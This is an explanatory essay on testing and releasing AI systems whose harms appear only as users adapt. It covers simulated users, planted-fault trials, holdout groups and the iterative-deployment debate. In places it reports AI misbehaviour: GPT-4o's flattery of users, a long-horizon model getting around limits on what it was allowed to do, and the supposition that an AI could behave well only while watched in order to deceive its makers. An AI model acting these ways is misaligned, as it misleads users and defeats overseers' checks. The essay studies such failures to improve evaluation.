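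In a shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This may explain why the ratings were misleading, since a user can enjoy a reply and, a month later, regret following it. But it doesn't explain why the review missed behaviour that was obvious within a weekend.

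OpenAI promised changes that address both problems. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests are positive. It would give more weight to the impressions of people who talk to the model, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version before release. It also planned to announce even small updates, because it had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it.

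The new evaluations could catch another model that flatters everyone from the first reply. They would be less useful against one that flatters only a small group, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, unless the testers include people like that group. OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. This should help when people come to regret a chatbot's advice, but not when they never find out that it was bad.

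## Tests before release that include people

Aircraft designers have long dealt with a fault that appears only when a pilot is at the controls. The pilot sees the nose rise and pushes it down, but the aircraft responds late or more strongly than expected. The pilot pulls it back up, and each correction makes the next swing larger. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses "pilot-involved" instead, because most severe cases result from the aircraft's design, even though investigators often blame the pilot.

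### How corrections can make the motion grow

Suppose an aircraft's nose has been 1 degree too high for a while, and every half second the pilot corrects a fixed share of the error. This share is the pilot's gain. If the controls respond late, each correction fits the error of half a second ago instead of the current one. The table shows the error in degrees at each step:

| Share corrected | No delay | Half a second late |
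|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13, 0 |
| 100% | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 150% | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 | 1, −0.5, −2, −1.3, 1.8, 3.6, 1.0, −4.4 |

Even a pilot who overcorrects soon levels the nose if there is no delay. With the delay, a pilot who makes small corrections still levels it, but one who corrects the whole error each time keeps the nose swinging up and down forever, and one who corrects by more than the error makes the swings grow.

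Real aircraft are more complicated, but small delays can matter. The National Research Council describes a test in which a helicopter pilot had to hover in a fixed position relative to a moving vehicle. When researchers added a tenth of a second of delay to the controls, the helicopter developed a clear tendency to oscillate. The delay may not have been the main cause, because the helicopter's movement could also have shaken the pilot's hand on the stick.

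Letting go of the controls can end the oscillation. In 1960 a T-38 training jet began to pitch violently after its pilot tried to correct a smaller disturbance. The forces reached 5 g in each direction within about one cycle and then rose to 8 g, close to what the aircraft could withstand. The motion ended when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

### A crash that simulators could not reproduce

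A pilot close to the ground can't safely let go of the stick. On 25 April 1992, a YF-22 prototype fighter was making low passes over a runway for photographs. When the pilot raised the landing gear after the second pass, the control software made the nose respond more strongly to the stick. The aircraft began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet and hit the runway after four or five swings. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was a write-off.

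The aircraft responded too strongly because it was using its thrust-vectoring nozzles, which tilt the engines' exhaust, not because anything had broken. Test procedures required the team to turn the nozzles off at low altitude, but the team had not done so.

The pilot's large corrections also created extra delay. The horizontal tail could turn at most 60 degrees per second and was swinging about 20 degrees each way, so a full sweep took about 0.67 seconds. Each half-cycle of the oscillation lasted about 0.75 seconds. The tail was therefore nearly always catching up with the pilot's earlier commands.

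Investigators tried to recreate the oscillation with pilots in simulators, but failed. The National Research Council warns that ground simulators can miss this kind of fault, partly because it is hard to make the pilot feel any urgency.

### Tasks that make pilots react strongly

In ordinary flight, pilots rarely need to make fast, precise corrections, so hundreds of calm test flights may reveal nothing. Test pilots therefore fly tracking tasks, which require them to follow a target closely and accept very little error. For example, they may have to:

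- keep a gunsight within 5 mils of a target, which is about 5 metres at a distance of a kilometre;
- stay within 2 feet of a set position in close formation;
- put a refuelling probe into the basket behind a tanker without touching its webbing;
- hold the nose at an exact angle just after touchdown.

Some of the tasks are deliberately harder than anything in normal service. The committee also rejects "a pilot would never do that" as a reason to leave a sequence of commands out of a test.

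A tracking task exposed a fault in the Boeing 777. On 24 July 1994, during the 35th landing of its test programme, the aircraft pitched up and down after touchdown. The first five test pilots had all landed it without difficulty. Engineers then gave a pilot the tracking task, which was to touch down and hold an exact nose angle, and a small oscillation appeared on the first attempt. They reduced one setting in the control software from 8 to 3 at touchdown, and control improved significantly when they repeated the task. The 777 simulator had the same fault, but there it only made the aircraft harder work to fly and the flying less precise.

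Test pilots quickly and unconsciously adapt to an aircraft's faults, which makes them worse at finding those faults. Several times, pilots from Boeing's customers were the first to encounter a new kind of oscillation on the 777. Airbus tries to include pilots who don't know the aircraft in its tests.

Approaching the danger gradually doesn't always help. The US Navy tested an F-14 with a backup control system that moved the tail much more slowly than usual. The pilot flew closer and closer to a tanker and had no trouble up to about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. When the probe touched the basket, the F-14 pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail with its wings vertical. In a later test with the same result, the pilot's stick movements tripled just before contact. At that point the pilot had switched from following the tanker, which needs accuracy to within feet, to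 aiming at the basket, which needs accuracy to within inches.

Arup's crowd tests on the Millennium Bridge showed a similar jump between 150 and 166 walkers. The engineers knew to increase the number of walkers, but someone testing an AI system first has to work out when users will react most strongly, such as when they are desperate for reassurance or have only an hour to finish a program.

### What AI tests leave out

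Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in most AI safety tests. One is that the tests are static, so they miss effects that build up over many messages. Another is that they treat all users as the same, although models can respond differently to different people. For example, researchers have found that some models refuse different dangerous questions depending on who seems to be asking.

Their remaining criticism is that the tests measure the model, even though the harm is a change in the person. A reviewer can label a reply as manipulative without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision. To find out, a tester has to measure people's beliefs, feelings or actions.

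Ibrahim and colleagues propose designing tests around three choices:

1. **The situation.** Testers decide what the user wants and how they use the model. Someone who hands over a whole task may react differently from someone who writes a report together with the model.
2. **The effect.** Testers write down how they think a feature of the model could affect a person, then measure each step. If they suspect that a warm tone leads people to follow bad advice, they vary the tone and count how many people follow the advice.
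3. **The people.** Testers choose between records of real conversations, controlled studies and simulated users. Real conversations show ordinary behaviour on a large scale but rarely reveal causes. Controlled studies can reveal causes, but they are expensive and artificial.

They also suggest a way to reduce the cost. Once an experiment with people has shown that a certain kind of reply does harm, a static test can check later models for that kind of reply. This works only as long as people keep reacting to it in the same way.

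### Judging everything that happened

A test that includes users produces a trajectory, which is the full record of what the system did, how people responded and what changed as a result. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe any evaluation as a procedure E that turns evidence X into judgements Y:

E: X → Y.

An interactive evaluation includes trajectories in which the system's earlier actions affect what it encounters later. A long conversation doesn't qualify if the tester wrote all the user's messages in advance.

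Xuan and colleagues find that many existing tests record the steps a system takes but score only the result. Suppose two coding agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks, so both score 80%. One notices and repairs most of its own mistakes, while the other deletes files it should have left alone in five of the tasks. They recommend reporting separate figures for the result, how the system reached it and the risks it created. They also want testers to state the exact conditions, including how the simulated user behaves and when the test stops, because small changes in these can alter the score.

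Some researchers try to score how the user changes during a conversation. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) estimates a user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions after every message and combines them into a weighted total, with more weight on emotion in emotional support conversations. This total could hide growing confusion in a user who feels better, which is a good reason to keep the four scores separate.

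Even a complete trajectory may not show how users have adapted. A programmer who reads a change carefully and approves it leaves much the same record as one who approves it unread. The tester can tell them apart only if some changes contain faults the tester knows about.

### What each kind of test can detect

The studies below used different methods and asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show what each method involves.

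| Method | Example | Size and length | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short laboratory study | Dell'Acqua's recruiters with AI advice | 181 people, about an hour | Recruiters with a 75% accurate AI decided better than those with an 85% accurate one |
| Randomised trial over weeks | ChatGPT by text or voice | 981 people, 28 days | No significant effect of the assigned version or topic |
| Simulated users | AI customer-service agent | 31 simulators, 165 tasks | The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people |

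A short study can detect quick reactions, such as people making less effort because the AI seems good. The researchers know the right answers and can assign people at random, so they can be fairly sure of the cause. But an hour-long study is too short for habits to form. In the Volvo study, distraction rose in two of the three groups only after the first two weeks.

A trial over several weeks can detect slower changes, but it may include too few people to reveal rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that nobody in a trial of 981 people was seriously harmed. Recruiting more vulnerable people would help, but researchers can't expose them to a chatbot they believe is dangerous.

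Simulated users avoid both problems. A developer can simulate thousands of people in crisis overnight without hurting anyone, and can repeat the same test on every new version. However, simulated users may not behave like real people.

### How well simulated users imitate people

A simulated user is usually a language model told to play a person with a certain goal, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). These models often drift from their assigned goal or personality. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes newer methods that train the models on messages from real users or reward them for staying in character.

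In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between real users and language models imitating them as scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since published the most detailed one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used a well-known test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but they also had 451 people play the role, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

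| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and complained less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two-fifths.

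Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100 for how closely simulators match people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Instructions based on the findings made one simulator more human in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

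The human participants were paid to play customers and had no money or holiday at stake, so real customers might be even less patient. The test's automatic scoring is also questionable, because people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It used 909 conversations in which people got help with maths or writing a document. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style gave ratings that agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

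The two results are compatible, because a simulator can rank assistants in roughly the right order while overestimating how often each one succeeds. Suppose three assistants succeed with people 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and a simulator adds 14 points to each. The order is still correct, but if the company requires 70% for release, two assistants pass instead of one. Simulators are therefore more useful for choosing between versions than for deciding whether any version is safe enough.

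An agent's success rate can drop because a simulator is more realistic or because it plays its role badly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants did worse when Naous and colleagues trained simulators on real conversations, apparently because cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent also did worse with four specially trained simulators, but probably because the simulators were bad at following their role.

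Simulators may also imitate some groups better than others. The survey cites research that found such differences between demographic groups and between speakers of different dialects. A simulator that matches the average user could still miss a danger to a few people, like the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' training experiment.

Testing with several simulators offers some protection against overestimating how well an assistant will do with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* found that assistants trained with one simulator did less well with people than with that simulator, and that their performance dropped similarly with other simulators. Zhou and colleagues agree that several simulators are better than one, but still want people to repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard.

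### Why a good imitation may still not adapt

A simulator could imitate current users perfectly and still mispredict how people will behave later, because its training data come from people using existing systems with the experience they have had so far. Most simulated users also start each conversation with no memory of the last one, so they can't become more trusting over a month.

In the earlier example, an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and users go from catching 80% of errors to catching 50%. A simulated programmer trained on the old assistant's users would still catch 80%, so the test would predict uncaught errors in 1% of changes instead of the true 2.5%. Lucas's objection to economic models applies here, because the simulator reproduces the habits people formed under the old system.

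The company could program its simulated users to check less after a run of good answers, but the result would depend on how quickly it made their checking decline. The simulation can still show how large a decline would be dangerous. In this example, the new assistant becomes worse than the old one if people catch less than 60% of its errors. A trial with people can then measure the share they catch.

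Records from several earlier versions would also help, if the versions differed in accuracy and the company tracked who used which. A simulator trained on these records could learn how users' checking changes as the assistant improves. It would be less reliable for a version much better than any in the records.

### An eight-week test for a coding assistant

Suppose a company is testing a new version of a coding assistant for this problem. In static tests, the old version introduces a fault in 10 of every 100 changes to a program, and the new version in 5. The company wants to know whether fewer faults will reach the finished program.

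It recruits 360 programmers, some of them new to coding assistants and some heavy users, and assigns them at random to three groups. Each programmer reviews about 100 changes a week. The company plants extra faults in some of them:

| Group | Assistant's own faults per 100 changes | Planted faults per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 1 |
| New version | 5 | 1 |
| New version made less accurate | 5 | 6 |

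The planted faults are copies of mistakes that the same version made in earlier tests. If they were easier to spot than its usual mistakes, programmers would seem more careful than they are. The first two groups can't receive many planted faults, because five more per 100 would make the new version seem as unreliable as the old one. Before the code reaches customers, software removes any planted faults that the programmers miss.

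The group with the less accurate version shows why users' checking changes. This group uses the same assistant as the new-version group and sees the same kinds of planted fault, so if it catches more faults than the new-version group, the lower accuracy is the reason. If it catches fewer than the old-version group, the new version's faults may be harder to see, or its explanations more persuasive.

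Without planted faults, the company would need experts to search the finished code for mistakes. They would have to review about 14,000 changes from each group to reliably distinguish 2 faults per 100 changes from 2.5.

Suppose programmers with the old version catch 80% of planted faults throughout, so about 2 real faults per 100 changes get through. With the new version, the results might look like this:

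| Weeks | Planted faults caught | Real faults that get through per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3–4 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 5–6 | 58% | 2.1 |
| 7–8 | 50% | 2.5 |

The new version appears to have halved the number of faults after two weeks, but after eight weeks it lets through 25% more faults than the old one.

Before the trial starts, the company writes down the result that would stop the release. A strict rule is to stop unless the 95% confidence interval for weeks 7 and 8 shows that fewer faults get through with the new version. Each group sees about 240 planted faults in those two weeks. If programmers with the new version catch 75% of them, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 fewer faults getting through per 100 changes, and the company can release it. If they catch 70%, the interval runs from 1.1 fewer to 0.1 more, so the company stops the release, although the new version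 is probably better. These intervals treat the assistants' own error rates as known exactly, so the true intervals would be somewhat wider.

The rule also needs to extend the trial if the share of faults caught is still clearly falling in week 8, even if the new version has otherwise passed. The company also has to count faults per programmer, because people may produce more code with a better assistant. If the new version lets through 1.5 faults per 100 changes but each programmer goes from 100 changes a week to 140, 2.1 faults get through per programmer each week, up from 2.0.

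The equivalent of a tracking task would be an urgent deadline. The company could give each programmer a few of these in randomly chosen weeks, so that their effect isn't confused with the effect of time. Before the first week and after the last, it could also test how well the programmers review code without the assistant. Lower scores on the second test would suggest lost skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues for measuring what people can do once the help ends, wherever they may still need to act without it.

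The trial would probably make the programmers look more careful than they usually are. They have to consent, so the company must tell them that some faults are deliberate, and this may keep them alert. Telling them about each fault they miss would make them even more alert, so the company should wait until the end of the trial to do that.

A more serious objection is that eight weeks is a long time for a company that releases a new version every month or two. But the company wouldn't need to repeat the trial for every version. It could use the difference between the two groups with the new assistant to estimate how much less people check when accuracy improves, and then predict the effect of the next small improvement. It would need a new trial after a large jump in accuracy, or if it changed how the assistant presents its work.

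## What release can reveal and what it can miss

An eight-week trial includes only a few hundred programmers, and they know that someone is studying them. After a release, a developer can learn for months from how everyone uses the system on work that matters to them. But by then any fault is already affecting real users.

Developers can limit the harm with a staged release, giving the system to progressively larger groups of users and checking the results before each increase. They can also keep a holdout group, a random sample of users who stay on the old version. Without a holdout group, developers who monitor users can see that behaviour has changed but can't tell whether the new version caused the change.

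*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a presentation about a nine-year experiment, explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep some users out of all of them. This lets them measure the combined effect of many small changes. Fifty changes that each make people spend 1% longer on an app look harmless individually, but together they compound to 64% more time.

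A holdout group works only if the two groups don't affect each other. It would not have worked on the Millennium Bridge, where everyone walks on the same deck. Similarly, if half a team gets a coding assistant, the other half still has to review the code the assistant writes, so the company would need to assign whole teams to one group or the other.

### How Google separated habits from first reactions

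People who see too many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. A short A/B test can therefore show that adding advertisements increases clicks, even if users later stop looking at them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning on its search pages.

Running the test for longer is not enough, because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements can also change, for example with the season or after another update. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model. Instead, they added a group that saw the new version for only one day. Each day they drew a fresh sample from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version. (They actually sampled browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

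With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Clicks per 1,000 searches | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 100 |
| New version, seen for one day | 130 | 120 |
| New version, seen since week 1 | 130 | 108 |

Clicks fell by 22 in the long-term group and by 10 among people seeing the new version for the first time, who had not had time to learn anything. The difference of 12 is the result of learning.

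Google also used a simpler method, showing both groups the same version at the end of the test. Any remaining difference had to come from what they had experienced before. In the example, the long-term group might now click 90 times per 1,000 searches instead of 100. But the answer comes only after the test, which can take months.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the advertisements and found that users' behaviour moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

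learned change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−rt)).

The learning rate, r, was about the same for all ten. If half the final change appears in the first month, for example, 87.5% appears within three months. In that case, a company that knows r can stop after a month and double the result to estimate the final change.

Google used these studies to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but don't give revenue figures.

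A chatbot company could copy the design by comparing people who have used a new model for three months with people who normally use the old one and get the new one for a day. This would be harder than counting clicks, because users might notice the switch and some effects need more than a day of conversation. The company also can't plant faults in its customers' real work to test how carefully they check it. Nobody has shown that trust in a chatbot changes over time in the same way as attention to advertisements.

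### Four conditions for finding a fault in time

A release is most likely to reveal a fault before it does much damage if the harm is visible, appears quickly and grows gradually with the number of users, and if the developer can reverse it.

| Case | Visible | Quick | Gradual | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sway of the Millennium Bridge | Yes | Yes, on the first day | No | Yes, by closing the bridge |
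| Run-off-road crashes with antilock brakes | Only in crash statistics | No, it took years of data | Probably | Hardly, because the cars were already on the road |
| Flattery after the GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Yes | Yes, within days | Probably | Yes, in about a day |
| Thinner review of AI-written code | Review rates are, missed faults often aren't | No | Not necessarily | Partly, because old faults stay in the product |
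| Dependence on a chatbot | Often not | No | Unknown | Not easily |

The GPT-4o update comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The bridge met three, but that didn't help on opening day, because the organisers had let the crowd grow past the critical number before anyone knew that such a number existed. The last two cases are the most worrying for AI, because a developer could increase the number of users many times before noticing a problem.

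### Failures that users don't mention

Complaints are the easiest sign of trouble to monitor, but many users don't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They counted 62,557 as failures of some kind:

| User's response to the failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
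| Showed that something was wrong | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to some problems but missed others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Gave no overt sign | 49,368 | 79% |

In many of the unseen failures, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer or a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked. In the most common kind, the user left without getting what they needed.

AI models, not people, identified these failures. Three models first tagged each turn of a conversation for signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and judged whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted.

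Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and another model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of judgements when reading the reports and 86% when reading the conversations. But two people who read the same summary of a film may agree about it more than two people who watched it, and both can still be wrong. The models agreed only moderately on some tags, including whether the chatbot had made a factual error. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations themselves to develop their categories, but they don't report how often the final judgements matched human ones.

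Mistakes in the method would probably make the share of unseen failures too high. Satisfied users don't complain, so a good conversation that a model wrongly labels a failure will usually be counted as an unseen one. If 20,000 of the 49,368 unseen failures were successes, the share would fall from 79% to 69%.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to react to the reply. In longer conversations, the share of unseen failures was 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people don't react when they stay long enough to do so.

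Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still unseen. But no users saw the new answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the mistakes.

Even at 50%, complaints are a poor measure of harm. Like reverts of faulty code, they can become rarer just because people notice fewer failures.

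Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose monitoring patterns across many interactions, such as sudden jumps in the amount of output or the same text structure appearing in unrelated work. Human reviewers would then interpret them. The proposal has not been tested on data, and to protect privacy it avoids tracking individuals across sessions, which makes user adaptation harder to detect. If experienced users check less while careful newcomers keep arriving, the average amount of checking may not change. A developer could instead follow a small group of volunteers and have experts review a random sample of their work.

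### When the next step crosses a threshold

A small group of users may not show even a small version of a problem that appears only above a threshold, so the early stages of a release can miss it. If the Millennium Bridge's operators had allowed 50 people on one span, then 100, then 200, the first two groups would have felt little, and the third would have exceeded a critical number of 195.

Smaller steps would help, but so would the warning sign described earlier, a sway that dies away more slowly as the crowd grows. With the damping and modal mass from the bridge example, the time it takes to shrink by half is:

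| People walking | Time to halve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 seconds |
| 50 | 7.2 seconds |
| 100 | 11 seconds |
| 150 | 23 seconds |
| 190 | 3.5 minutes |
| 200 | Never, because the sway grows |

The engineers could predict the threshold without testing crowds close to it. The rate of recovery is one divided by the time the sway takes to halve, and each walker reduces it by the same amount. It falls from 0.187 per second on the empty bridge to 0.091 with 100 people. Extending this linear decline gives a rate of zero at about 195 people, which is the predicted threshold.

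A backlog of code reviews can give a similar warning. A team that can review 100 changes a day will clear a backlog of 50 in five days if 90 new changes arrive each day. If 98 arrive each day, it will take 25 days, and if 102 arrive, the backlog will never clear. A manager who sees each backlog take longer to clear than the last has time to act.

But reviewers can also respond by approving more changes without comment, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Then there is no longer a backlog to serve as a warning.

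Slower recovery also gives no warning if people suddenly change how they react, as the F-14 pilot did when he began aiming for the tanker's basket. A linear extrapolation from his earlier approaches would not have predicted what happened.

Adding users to a chatbot may not bring the threshold closer. In the model of belief spirals, each user has a separate tipping point, and other users don't move her towards it. Longer conversations give her more chances to cross it. A developer worried about this could therefore increase the length of conversations or how much the chatbot remembers in stages, as well as the number of users.

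### Can developers learn by releasing?

OpenAI makes its case for learning from use in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, also gives society time to adapt.

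OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. When staff began using a model that could work by itself for long periods, it got around some of the limits on what it was allowed to do. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

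This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. But these faults were in the model's behaviour, and staff could see them in its records within weeks. The case is weak evidence that the same approach would reveal a slow change in users, and OpenAI does not describe a comparison group that could have shown such a change.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see what goes wrong with AI and fix it, so most of the danger lies in cases where they can't. For example, an AI might suddenly become much more capable, or behave well only to deceive its makers. Wentworth also describes simpler ways to miss a problem.

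In one example, a manager rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the manager's figures improve while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it fixes the problems people notice and hides the rest. Another example is leaded petrol, which made engines run better but did harm that only decades of large-scale use could reveal.

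One reader replied that iteration can partly succeed, since training on ratings can fix some problems while hiding others, and may still make the difference between success and failure. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, and that extra work of this kind rarely makes that difference. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects instead that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people can check them against the world, so giving up on experiments may be no safer.

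*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody has to run an experiment that could kill everyone, and that a company building superintelligence should first show that the system won't do that. OpenAI accepts that there is a limit to learning from release, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. The essay's author and OpenAI disagree partly about who has to prove what, and how early.

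Much of this dispute isn't about user adaptation:

| Reason that learning by release might fail | User adaptation | Deception or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People reward results that only look good | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows what to look for | Yes | Yes |
| The harm takes years to appear | Yes | Sometimes |
| The AI behaves well because it is being watched | No | Yes |
| The first serious failure is irreversible for everyone | Unlikely | Possible |

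MIRI's argument depends mainly on the case in the last row, so it is a weak reason not to release a coding assistant whose users may become careless. A gradual release with a holdout group and a long follow-up is reasonable for such a product. Those precautions protect much less well against an AI that deliberately hides its faults, because it can behave well for as long as the test lasts.

Wentworth's error messages and leaded petrol are more serious objections here, since neither depends on a deceptive AI. They also make the standard of proof important. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. When users change slowly, the evidence is almost never incontrovertible and the danger is rarely immediate.

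In hoping that society will adapt, OpenAI also assumes that adaptation helps. People may learn what a chatbot gets wrong, but they may also stop checking its answers or come to depend on it.

### The cost of taking a model away

A model can be hard to withdraw once people are used to it, as OpenAI discovered in August 2025 when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

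*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Lai argues that taking away the choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest.

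The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts can't show how many users were attached to GPT-4o, or whether the attachment harmed them. Someone who has spent months fitting a tool into their work has good reason to object when it disappears. Still, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would be a safety problem if the model turned out to be harmful.

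OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It then made the personalities of newer models more adjustable and, on 29 January 2026, announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of them protested again, partly because they found the new model cold.

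The rollback of April 2025 had been much easier, because people had used the flattering update for only a few days and the previous version was familiar. A developer who relies on release to find slow harms may need a year of use to learn that a model makes people dependent, and by then many users will not want to give it up. Telling users from the start that a model is temporary, and letting old and new versions overlap, would make withdrawal less painful. A developer who suspects dependence could also stop offering the model to new users while gathering evidence, so that fewer people have to give it up later.
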